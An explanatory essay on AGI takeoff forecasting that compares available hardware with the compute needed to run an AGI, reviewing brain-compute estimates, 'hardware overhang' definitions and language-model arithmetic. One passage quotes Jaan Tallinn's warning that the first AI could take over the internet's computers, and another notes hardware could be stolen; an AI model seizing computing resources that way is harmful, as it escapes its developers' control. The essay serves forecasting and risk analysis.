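# Will the first AGI have too little, enough or far more hardware than a human brain's equivalent?

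## What is being compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do virtually all the cognitive work a human can. An AGI would be software, so the available computers would limit how fast it could run. When the first AGI is finished, those computers may be too weak to run it at human speed, just about powerful enough to run one copy at that speed, or powerful enough to run one many times faster or a million copies at once.

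The answer matters mostly because it affects how quickly AI improves after the first AGI. A single AGI at human speed adds roughly one worker to the world, but a million of them could outnumber the staff of any AI company and work on building better AI. Researchers call the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it the *takeoff*, and spare hardware is one reason to expect a quick one. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* give his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Other writers use these terms differently. Below, a fast takeoff lasts months or less, and a slow one lasts years or decades.

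### Operations, training and running

The usual unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer does each second. A computer running at a billion FLOP/s does in one second what would take a person about 32 years at one addition a second, without sleeping. The numbers in this subject are much larger than a billion, so it helps to write them as powers of ten. For example, 10¹⁵ is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros.

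FLOP measures an amount of computing and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per minute. Both are needed because AI developers use computers for two separate jobs. To *train* a model, a developer feeds it a huge body of text or other data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. This happens once, and the total computing it takes, measured in FLOP, is called the training compute. To *run* the finished model, the developer needs hardware that can perform a certain number of operations per second, measured in FLOP/s, for as long as the model is working.

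Suppose a developer owns a cluster (a large group of linked chips) that does 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and trains a model on it for 10⁷ seconds, or about four months. The training compute is 10²⁶ FLOP. If the finished model needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to think at human speed, the same cluster can run 10,000 copies, or *instances*, of it once training ends.

devrandom (2024), in *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, did this sum for a real model. Meta trained its language model Llama 3 70B on about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One H100 can produce about 2,000 tokens per second from a model of that kind, a token being a word or a piece of one. If one instance needs 40 tokens per second to work at a useful pace, a chip can run 50 instances, and the cluster that trained the model can run 1.2 million.

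Llama 3 70B is not an AGI, and the figure carries over to an AGI only if the ratio of training hardware to running hardware stays about the same. devrandom assumes that it does, partly because the amount of data a child takes in through the eyes may not be far below what a language model trains on, but that comparison is only a rough guide. devrandom also mentions two ways the number could be much smaller. Developers might reach AGI early by combining many weaker models, so that each instance needs a lot of hardware, or they might find a method that needs a smaller training cluster. Still, the calculation shows why nobody can infer the hardware needed to run an AGI from the hardware needed to make one.

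### The hardware ratio

Discussions of AI and the brain tend to run three quantities together. Keeping them apart removes a lot of confusion.

The *brain budget*, B, is the computing power, in FLOP/s, that would be enough to do what a human brain does. Estimates of B differ by several powers of ten. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) reviewed such estimates and asked when hardware would reach them. He treated how to create the software as a separate question.

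The *running requirement* is the FLOP/s needed to run one trained AGI at human speed. It need not equal B. An AGI might need a hundred times as much computing as the brain to do the same work, or a thousandth as much. The running requirement is therefore kB, where k is above 1 if the AGI is less efficient than a brain and below 1 if it is more efficient.

The last quantity is H, the hardware that is available, again in FLOP/s. The *hardware ratio* is then

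H / (kB)

A ratio below 1 means that the hardware is too weak to run the AGI at human speed. A ratio near 1 means that the hardware is roughly enough, and a ratio far above 1 means that there is far more than needed. These boundaries are approximate, and it matters little whether a ratio of 2 counts as "roughly enough".

A few round numbers, which are not estimates of anything, show how much depends on k:

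| | B | k | Running requirement (kB) | H | Hardware ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware equal to a brain, inefficient AGI | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 0.01 |
| Hardware equal to a brain, AGI as efficient as a brain | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Hardware a tenth of a brain, very efficient AGI | 10¹⁵ | 0.001 | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 100 |

In the top row, the computer has exactly the computing power of a human brain, but the AGI needs a hundred seconds for each second of human thought, so eight hours of human work takes it 33 days of continuous running. In the bottom row, the computer has only a tenth of the brain's computing power and can run a hundred AGIs. News that a machine has "reached the power of the human brain" is about H and B, and we can't tell which case holds without also knowing k.

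The ratio measures total thinking. In a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, listed three uses for spare hardware: more copies, faster copies or bigger ones. Adding copies is easier than speeding one up, because each copy can run independently on its own chips. A single language model has to produce its tokens one after another, and extra chips do little to speed that up. devrandom gives 300 tokens per second for a single 70B instance on a specialised accelerator, the GroqChip. That is seven or eight times the baseline of 40, whereas the training cluster could run more than a million copies. A hardware ratio of a million therefore suggests a large population of copies more than a single mind running a million times faster.

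Memory is a separate constraint. A chip may do enough operations per second but have too little memory to hold the model, or too little bandwidth to move the model's numbers to the arithmetic units fast enough. In either case, the ratio in FLOP/s overstates how much usable hardware the AGI has relative to a brain.

### Whose hardware counts

H has no value until somebody says which computers are in it. Take an AGI that needs exactly one chip to run at human speed, and another that needs 100,000 chips. Give the developer 100,000 chips and the world ten million. (These are round numbers again.)

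| Hardware counted | Ratio if the AGI needs 1 chip | Ratio if the AGI needs 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 1 | 0.00001 |
| The developer's 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 1 |
| The world's 10 million chips | 10 million | 100 |

The right-hand column shows all three cases for a single AGI on a single day. The left-hand column can also mislead. Millions of these chips exist, so "one AGI per chip" means the world could run millions of AGIs, even though it sounds like a rough balance between hardware and software.

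Two people who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about whether hardware will be scarce. The blog post *future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who used the widest count when he warned that the first AI would find a whole internet of computers to take over. A commenter on the forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* argued instead that forecasts and decisions should depend on how much hardware a laboratory uses and how much it could use if it wanted, not on the global supply.

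The commenter has the better starting point, because on the first day only the developer has the model, and the model can use only the developer's own chips unless more are bought, leased or stolen. The rest of the world's stock belongs to other people, who are using it for other things, so it matters only as a reserve. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom thought that a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware, and that a surge in demand from AI could raise prices and so lead to more capacity. But buying takes time, which affects how fast one case turns into another.

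From here on, H means the hardware that the developer of the first AGI controls when the AGI is finished. That includes chips it rents and chips that are serving its customers, since it can reassign both.

### The term "hardware overhang"

Writers on AI call the abundant case a hardware overhang. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, defines it in *Hardware overhang* (2018) as a situation where "enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists" when the software for such systems arrives. Whoever finishes one AGI could then have many almost at once. AI Impacts also describes the opposite situation, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the earliest AGIs stay rare. A hardware overhang means that H/(kB) is far above 1 when the first AGI arrives. AI Impacts counts any hardware that people could divert to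 running such systems, whoever owns it, so its definition is broader than one that counts only the developer's chips.

The idea is older than that page. In *Hard Takeoff*, part of his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could bring a sudden jump. The phrase was in use by October 2010, when Sandberg used it in his blog post to explain a talk that he and Carl Shulman had just given in Munich. They published the talk as Shulman and Sandberg (2010), *Implications of a software-limited singularity*.

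Their argument depends on what holds AGI back. If the obstacle is hardware, somebody will build the first AGI about as soon as the biggest affordable computer can run it, leaving little computing power for extra copies. If the obstacle is software, hardware will keep improving past the point of need while researchers look for the missing ideas. For example, if computing per dollar doubles every two years and the ideas come twenty years late, the same money will buy about a thousand times the computing that one AGI requires. Sandberg concluded that an early AGI should bring a gradual takeoff and a late one a sharp takeoff, and he found it hard to make a coherent case for a late AGI with a smooth takeoff.

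Salamon (2011) made the software half of this argument without using the phrase. A few months later, Tallinn spoke of "a massive hardware overhang", with the first AI on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. The discussion forum LessWrong had a wiki entry for a variant of the phrase, "computing overhang", by October 2012 (*Computing Overhang*, revision history). The entry cites a 2012 book chapter on the intelligence explosion by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) also use the variant in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. They imagine that computing power keeps doubling while the algorithms prove "fiendishly difficult", so that when the software comes, AIs spread across the existing machines and soon outnumber people. They add that such minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than ours, but a large hardware ratio supports this claim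 least well.

All these writers attribute the overhang to a delay, during which hardware accumulates because the software is late. devrandom describes an overhang that needs no delay. If making an AGI takes vastly more computing than running it, a developer that needs all its hardware to train the first one can then use that hardware to run a great many copies. In his hardware-limited branch, where little hardware is left over, Sandberg implicitly assumes that running the AGI is the most demanding step, but for a model like Llama 3 70B, training is much more demanding.

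"Overhang" has also acquired a looser meaning. LessWrong defines a computing overhang as a situation where new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its example, from a 2010 report to the US president, is a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for the remaining 43,000. hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* uses the term in much the same way for chess. In 1997, beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, took a supercomputer, Deep Blue. The modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on a 1994 personal-computer chip.

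In these cases k falls, which can easily happen without an overhang in AI Impacts' sense. If the first AGI uses every chip its developer has, the ratio is 1. If better software does the same work a year later with a hundredth of the computing, the ratio rises to 100 without any added chips. Under the loose definition, there was an overhang from the start because the better algorithm could already have been found, but under the strict one there was none because the ratio was 1 when the first AGI arrived.

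*Taboo "compute overhang"* collects further meanings and recommends that people drop the term or define it each time. When its author asked friends what the phrase meant, the most common answer was that hardware sufficient for human-level AI already exists. The post calls that meaning useless, and its comments give a good reason. With arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would suffice, so the statement is empty until someone specifies the methods. The ratio specifies them through k, which describes the first AGI somebody actually builds, not the best one possible. The author prefers a different meaning, that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. This claim about training bears on whether a pause in AI development would lead to a sudden jump later. Below, "hardware overhang" without a qualifier has the older meaning of enough hardware to run many AGIs on the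 first day.

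## Whether an AGI would need more or less computing than a brain

Even an exact figure for the brain's computing would not determine k, because an AGI would be different software on a different kind of machine. Guesses about how much computing it would need range from that of a 1995 home computer to far more than a brain's. They differ partly because people disagree about how intelligence works, and partly because some guesses are about the first AGI and others are about a later one. The first will probably be less efficient than one that engineers have spent years improving.

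### Why it might need less

Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and child-rearing. Science is only a few centuries old and programming is younger, so evolution has had almost no time to adapt the brain to either. A brain also devotes part of its capacity to smell, balance and movement, which an AI doesn't need to prove a theorem. A machine built purely for intellectual work might therefore do that work with less computing than a brain.

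Chess is the clearest example of a task that needs far less computing than a human brain. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes "a brain very much smaller than an insect brain". Steven Byrnes quotes this remark in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) and compares the sizes. The network in a program like AlphaZero, which taught itself superhuman chess, probably has fewer than 50 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses, the connections between neurons. hippke similarly found that a 1994 personal-computer chip can play at Kasparov's level.

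Christiano went further, suggesting that an AI no smarter than a crow might outcompete people at science and engineering if someone designed it for those tasks. He called this conceivable, not likely. Science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but he thought it unclear how much better. Chess has a few fixed rules, and a program can try millions of continuations without knowing anything else about the world. The success of chess programs shows that k can be tiny for one narrow skill, but this is weak evidence about all human skills together.

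A more general argument is that running an algorithm can take less computing than simulating the machine that runs it. In a note from December 2025, Byrnes illustrates this with the Super Nintendo, an old games console that ran at about 3 million cycles per second. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly struggled to make his version keep up on a PC running a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, people were already playing the same games on PCs at 25 million cycles per second, about eight times the console's speed, using software that imitated the console less exactly. Likewise, somebody who understood what the brain's circuits compute could program that computation directly, without simulating the neurons. The saving depends on knowing which details can be dropped, and for most of the brain nobody knows that yet.

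### Byrnes's estimate: one gaming computer

Byrnes used these considerations to estimate how much computing it would take to run an AGI that could do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, a higher standard than doing an ordinary person's work. He gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run it at human speed. He gave an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

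Byrnes starts from the view that an AGI would need no more computing than the brain does, so k is at most 1. Some researchers reject this because evolution may have filled the brain with finely tuned machinery that programmers will take a long time to match. Byrnes thinks a small team could find the settings that matter by trial and error. He doesn't expect a better design to reduce the computing dramatically, and guesses that dropping smell and other irrelevant processing would save about half.

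Byrnes adapts an estimate of the brain budget by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who counted 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals crossing the brain's synapses each second and allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for each. That gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes lowers the top of the signal count to 10¹⁴. He argues that the higher count treats all neurons as if they had as many connections as the large cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that most synapses carry a signal only about once every ten seconds. He also settles on 1 FLOP per signal, partly because one model of what these cells do reduces to AND and OR operations. This gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090 performs. He believes that rewriting the brain's algorithms for silicon would save perhaps another factor of 100, though he admits that he has no justification for that number. His estimate of 10¹⁴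 doesn't include this saving, so the actual requirement could be lower.

Byrnes estimates that the human cortex stores about 10 gigabytes of information, or roughly 100 billion bits. He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, which would take up about 100 gigabytes in compressed form. He guesses that it holds 100 times as much knowledge of grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any one person, so a person's knowledge of this kind would take up about 1 gigabyte. He thinks that about a tenth of the cortex stores such knowledge, which gives 10 gigabytes for the whole. As a check, somebody who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would end up with about the same amount.

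The brain has some 100 trillion synapses, so each would hold about a thousandth of a bit. This is less wasteful than it seems, because synapses also do the calculating. A fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses. Each small patch of the visual cortex also has to learn separately how to detect an edge, whereas an artificial network can apply one set of numbers across the whole image.

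The last step concerns memory bandwidth. An RTX 4090 can read about 1,000 gigabytes from its memory each second, so it could go through everything the person knows 100 times a second. Byrnes thinks this is very likely enough, especially since people seem to use only a small part of their memory for any one thought.

The memory figure is the weakest part of the estimate. One commenter objected that it comes close to assuming the conclusion, because it depends on the assumption that a 2022 language model already has all the capacity that human-level language requires. In June 2024 Byrnes raised his upper limit from 10 gigabytes to 100 because Kim Peek, a man with an extraordinary memory, was said to know at least 9,000 books almost word for word, and the books alone would take about 3 gigabytes or more. He also accepted that a brain may need far more capacity than its useful knowledge would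 fill, because learning involves keeping track of a huge number of tentative guesses, nearly all of them wrong.

He kept his figures of 75% and 85%, saying that he had already allowed for such errors. But the margin for error is smaller for memory than for arithmetic. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would not fit, and even if it did, the card could read it only ten times a second. The single-card claim now depends on the true figure being well below the new limit.

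Yudkowsky went much further in a conversation that Byrnes quotes. He said he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually levelled off at an AGI that runs on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably write one for the 286, a chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim, and there are good reasons to doubt both. A 286 is too slow to perform a few operations on every pixel of a live video. It can also address only 16 megabytes of memory, about a six-hundredth of Byrnes's original figure for an adult's knowledge, and a typical home computer of 1995 had no more than that. Yudkowsky was also describing the end of a process that he thought might take humans a hundred or a thousand years, so the first AGI could need a data centre even if he is right.

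### Why it might need more

Byrnes's own estimate is for about three years after the method for building such an AGI becomes widely known. He considers the objection that the first AGIs will be so inefficient that they barely run on the world's largest computers. He replies that people try far more ideas on small machines than on large ones, so a university group or a start-up might find a much better algorithm and bring it to human level on whatever hardware it has.

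That could happen, but the objection is stronger here than in Byrnes's post, because k describes the first AGI, and nobody will have had three years to clean up its code. Developers routinely make large reductions in the computing they need after a first success. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model of a given quality falls roughly threefold a year. Byrnes also says that if he is wrong by a factor of a thousand or more, the most likely reason is that researchers missed some principle that makes the brain efficient and made up for it with scale.

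Another reason to expect a higher k is that today's chips are poorly suited to the way the brain computes. A neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, and few neurons are firing at any moment. Graphics chips get their speed by multiplying large, full blocks of numbers. When most of the numbers in a block are zeros, the chip usually multiplies those too.

A commenter on Byrnes's post calculated how much computing this would take. The commenter is probably Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, since Byrnes credits him with much the same criticism of a draft. The brain's 10¹⁴ synapses become at least 10¹⁵ entries when laid out as full blocks, most of them zero. Updating all the entries 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

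Memory bandwidth is a problem even without the zeros. When a chip runs a single copy of a network, it has to fetch each parameter from memory every time it uses it, and it does very little arithmetic per fetch. The commenter estimated about one byte of memory traffic per FLOP. At that rate, a brain-sized network running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 delivers 10¹². Supplying that bandwidth would take 100 cards, although one card could do the arithmetic.

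Another commenter, a computer engineer, reached a similar result for storage. He assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and updated every connection a thousand times a second, which takes 6.8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At peak speed, 17 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that. But at one byte per connection, the network fills 68 terabytes, and holding it takes about 850 H100s. His update rate is very high, since by Byrnes's figure a typical synapse carries a signal once every ten seconds, but a lower rate would reduce the number of operations without reducing the storage.

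All of this assumes that the AGI is a network with about as many connections as a brain. Byrnes rejects that assumption because he thinks a programmer could store the same knowledge far more compactly. The first commenter answered that a system can save memory only by doing more arithmetic. A network that packs its knowledge tightly has to use all its parameters at every step, whereas a large, sparse one can look up the few it needs.

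Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) also count synapses in *Physical Foundation Models*, but arrive at a larger number. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, and a real neuron behaves in far more complicated ways than an artificial one, so they suggest that human-level intelligence may require 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps even 10¹⁸ or 10²¹. The largest current models have about 10¹². They offer this as a reasonable hypothesis, in a paper proposing a new kind of hardware for very large models. Ordinary computers would handle models of these sizes badly. At one byte per parameter, a memory link carrying a trillion bits per second would need 90 days to read a model of 10¹⁸ parameters once.

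Language models complicate estimates of an AGI's computing needs that rely on counting synapses. The speculative essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that GPT-3 has about a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and that many neuroscience results suggest each synapse is worth thousands of parameters. Yet GPT-3 seems to do at least a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does. Either brains use their connections wastefully or the extra ones serve a purpose that tests of knowledge don't detect. The essay favours the second explanation, that a network with far more connections than it needs to store what it learns may generalise better from few examples. If so, an AGI that learns new jobs as readily as a person might need the extra connections too.

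The highest forecast Byrnes cites for the computing power needed to run an AGI comes from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts. In January 2023, the median of 108 forecasters was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI at human parity, 3,000 times his own limit. The dates of these estimates matter when comparing them.

| Estimate | Requirement | Time it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A home computer from 1995 | After perhaps 100 to 1,000 years of human work on the software |
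| Byrnes | At most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | About three years after the method becomes widely known |
| Metaculus median, January 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Five years after the first demonstration |

Timing can't explain the gap between Byrnes and Metaculus, since the forecasters allowed more time for improvement and still gave the higher figure. Byrnes suspected that many of them pictured an enormous version of the language models of the time. The Metaculus test was easier than matching von Neumann, and he thought such a model might pass it by brute force, though it would need a correspondingly large amount of computing to run.

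### What a current language model uses

A language model needs about 2 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, because each of those parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Long texts need some more, because the model also compares each token with the earlier ones. Training takes about three times as much, or 6 FLOP per parameter per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter.

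Byrnes used GPT-3 to test the claim that compact storage makes thinking require more computing. He supposed that processing one token, including the training step, is roughly like a human thought lasting 0.3 seconds. If a tenth of the cortex handles language and similar matters at 10¹³ FLOP/s, that thought takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, ten times less. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, only three times less than the brain. The commenter who is probably Cannell assumed a less active brain and found the two roughly equal.

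Nobody knows whether a token is much like a thought, so neither a factor of ten nor a factor of three is very significant. But if the trade-off were severe, compact storage should require far more arithmetic, and neither calculation shows this. The commenter replied that the brain has another advantage, because it learns language from several hundred times less text. That advantage is in training, and it reduces the computing needed to run an AGI only if the AGI has to keep learning while it works.

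Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, meaning the ones it uses for each token. At about 2 FLOP per active parameter, each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. Generating 50 tokens per second, more than ten times as fast as people talk, therefore takes 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to the middle of Carlsmith's range, the model needs 200 times less.

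k may be higher than 1/200, because researchers don't agree that models like this one are AGIs, and the abilities still missing may need the most computing. The model may also need many tokens to do what a person does in a single thought, in which case 50 tokens per second would be slower than a person on hard problems. But an AGI would have to use more than 200 times as much computing as this model before it needed more than a brain, since 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to generate 10,000 of the model's tokens every second. If an AGI needed ten times as many active parameters and ten times as many tokens per second, it would use 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, half of the brain's 10¹⁵. If it had the 10¹⁵ parameters that Wright and colleagues suggest, all of them active, it would need 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at 50 tokens per second, as much as a hundred brains.

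This evidence is better than the evidence from chess because a language model uses the same parameters to write code, translate, summarise and answer questions about law, whereas a chess program only plays chess. k already seems to be below 1 for these tasks, unless a brain needs less than 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is half the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The example is not evidence about k for tasks that a person can do and the model can't.

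The bandwidth objection is stronger for one copy of an AGI than for many copies run together. If each parameter takes one byte, a chip running the model has to read 49 gigabytes from memory for every token. A card with the RTX 4090's bandwidth could produce about 20 tokens per second, while its arithmetic units could handle more than 800. (The card's memory is too small to hold the model, but larger chips have the same kind of imbalance.) Data centres reduce the problem by running many instances together, so that each parameter read from memory serves several of them. This leaves much less of the arithmetic capacity idle than running one AGI on one machine. The first copy therefore needs much more hardware than each additional copy, which is a bigger problem for a hobbyist with a gaming PC than for a developer with a data centre.

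### How far software could improve

If k starts high, better software can bring it down. The most detailed attempt to estimate how far is *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI. The paper looks at training efficiency. It puts a human lifetime of learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. The first AI that can fully take over AI research might need 10²⁸ FLOP to train, which would make it 10,000 times less efficient at learning than a person. For this calculation, the paper simply assumes that the finished AI does as much per FLOP as a human expert, meaning that k is 1.

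The largest item on the paper's list of ways a learner could improve on a human comes from research on training data. According to the Chinchilla scaling laws, a developer with a fixed training budget gets the best language model by using about 20 tokens for each parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so at the same ratio it would need 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. If it takes in one piece per second, that would require more than 60 million years of experience, while 30 years provides only about 10⁹ pieces. By this rule, the brain is far too large for the data it learns from, and a much smaller network with more data could match it using 10,000 to 100,000 times less training computing.

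The size of that network follows from the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each piece of data. Dividing 10²⁴ FLOP by about 30,000 leaves 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, enough to train half a billion parameters on ten billion pieces of data. Such a network has about half as many connections as a honeybee's brain. At the same number of steps per second, running it would take some 200,000 times less computing than running a network the size of a human brain.

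James Tillman, a research fellow at Forethought, doubts this estimate. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with Tillman and Tom Davidson, describes what the estimate implies as an ideal brain the size of a honeybee's that learns for a million years. (Ten billion pieces of data at one per second would take only about 300 years, so the million years presumably comes from a different way of counting.)

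His doubt is well founded. The scaling laws describe one family of artificial networks learning to predict text, and Forethought warns that the brain may follow quite different ones. Byrnes is sceptical for the same reason, although he sees some truth in the idea that people die too young to make full use of their brains. The figure of "one piece of data per second" is also little more than a placeholder. The strongest reason for doubt is that developers have trained many language models with about half a billion parameters on far more than ten billion tokens, and none of them comes close to a human being, so the networks that the laws describe can't yet match the brain with so few connections.

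The ceiling also depends on Forethought's other items, which include better teaching material, more time on relevant subjects, and learning methods that biology rules out, such as adjusting every connection at once according to its effect on the final result. Multiplying all the items together puts the limit 4 to 14 powers of ten above human learning, though the paper lowers the top to 10 because some of them may overlap. Without the scaling-law item, the same multiplication gives roughly 3 to 9. An earlier research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), used similar reasoning to estimate about 13 powers of ten of possible software gains, counted from a future AI that is less efficient than a person. Forethought says most of the individual factors are guesses, so the totals show little more than that human learning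 is probably not the limit.

All these gains concern learning, while k concerns running. Forethought estimates that making training four times as efficient makes running two to four times as efficient. If that pattern held over a 10,000-fold gain in training, running would become 100 to 10,000 times as efficient, and an AGI that began level with the brain would end with a k between 0.01 and 0.0001. But Forethought uses its ceiling to measure how much more capable an AI could become with the same training computing, not how small a computer could do human-level work, and it rules out ever getting a top expert's performance from a basic calculator.

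## How much hardware will be in place when AGI arrives

The last quantity in the hardware ratio is H, the computing power that the developer of the first AGI controls when it completes the system. H depends on when that happens and on what prevented it from happening sooner.

### Early and gradual, or late and sharp

In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg challenged a popular forecast. The roboticist Hans Moravec and others had argued that computers more powerful than a human brain would be cheap within several decades, and that somebody would write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. In the version given in *Why early singularities are softer*, brain-equivalent processors are cheap by 2040, human-level AI follows within 30 years, and an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs build ever better AIs, happens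 by 2070.

Sandberg accepted that hardware would become cheap. He also thought it moderately plausible that human-level AI would set off an intelligence explosion, because people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast. Critics of the forecast usually disputed that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI. People can have fast computers without knowing how to program them to think, so the world might have plenty of cheap hardware for a long time without having AGI.

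Shulman and Sandberg worked out how much hardware there would be if the critics were wrong and if they were right. They also assumed that an AI with more hardware does more intellectual work.

If the critics are wrong and hardware is the last obstacle, somebody will build the first AGI as soon as the biggest affordable machine can run it. Sandberg had in mind a future counterpart of Sequoia, an American government supercomputer, or of Google's servers. One AGI would take up nearly the whole machine, so the hardware ratio would be close to 1, and the number of AGIs could grow only as fast as people built more hardware.

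Now suppose the critics are right and software is the last obstacle. Hardware passes the running requirement and keeps growing until the ideas turn up. If the developer's hardware grows by a factor of g each year, and the software comes d years after the hardware was sufficient, then

hardware ratio on arrival = gᵈ

With a doubling every two years, g is about 1.4, so a ratio of 1,000 took a 20-year delay in the earlier example. AI developers' computing power has lately grown much faster. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, a five-year delay is enough for a ratio of 1,000. Most of this growth came from renting more chips rather than from better ones, so it can't go on for very long.

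The harder the software is to write, therefore, the later AGI arrives and the sharper the takeoff. Sandberg found it hard to argue for a late AGI with a smooth takeoff, but it could happen if running an AGI requires thousands of times the brain's computing power, or if chips stop improving. Hardware would then still be the last obstacle in 2060. The argument more or less relies on hardware soon being sufficient, and whether it will be depends on k.

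### Whether hardware or software holds AI back

Much of Shulman and Sandberg's talk was about how much AI had improved because of better hardware. According to *Why early singularities are softer*, the link existed but was weak in many fields. Faster computers had helped with chess, text processing, computer vision and the use of larger datasets, and had drawn more smart people into computer science. But better software often brought bigger improvements. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much.

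Sandberg concluded that AI was probably held back by a lack of rare insights, which have to come one after another. If so, 10,000 people working for one year are unlikely to achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten. Salamon wrote a few months later that most AI researchers also suspected software was the bottleneck.

The billionfold comparison is weaker than it looks, because performance can grow much more slowly than computing power. A blog post from Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, plots the Elo ratings of chess programs over more than 30 years. A 100-point lead in Elo means an expected score of 64%. Ratings rose in a nearly straight line while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially, so each doubling of the inputs added about the same number of points. A billionfold increase is only about 30 doublings. Hardware could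 therefore have produced most of the progress in AI since 1970 without making anything a billion times better.

Chess also gives a rough split between software and hardware progress. By hippke's measurements, newer chess algorithms reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 100, which equals about ten years of hardware progress. Software mattered a great deal, but hardware improved by more than that over several decades.

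Newer evidence, from language models, suggests that hardware matters even more. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better software has also cut the computing needed for a given quality by roughly a factor of three a year. Together, these increase effective compute (physical computing multiplied by the gains from more efficient software) about fifteenfold a year, and physical computing accounts for about 60% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. Companies' willingness to pay for so much more computing each year also suggests that better ideas alone would not be enough.

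AI development in the 2020s looks more like the hardware-limited case, in which developers use about as much computing power as they can get. By Shulman and Sandberg's reasoning, an AGI developed this way should have little hardware to spare.

### Why training leaves so much hardware behind

That conclusion fails if hardware is the bottleneck for training the first AGI but not for running it. A developer may need all its chips for training, and those chips become free when training ends. For a language model, the two rules in the previous section determine the size of the surplus.

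Let N be the number of parameters the model uses per token, D the number of tokens it trains on, T the training time in seconds, and s the number of tokens per second one instance must produce to keep up with a person.

- Training takes 6ND FLOP, so the hardware has to deliver 6ND / T FLOP/s.
- Running one instance takes 2Ns FLOP/s.
- Dividing the first rate by the second gives

instances = 3D / (Ts)

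For a given amount of training data, the number of instances the training hardware can run does not depend on the model's size, because a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as much computing both to train and to run. A commenter on devrandom's post made this point and added that developers in practice give larger models more data. D then rises with N, and so does the number of instances.

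If the hardware trains a model on D = 2 × 10¹³ tokens in T = 100 days, it processes 2.3 million tokens per second. Generating a token takes a third as much computing as training on one, so the same hardware can generate 6.9 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 139,000 instances at s = 50 tokens per second each.

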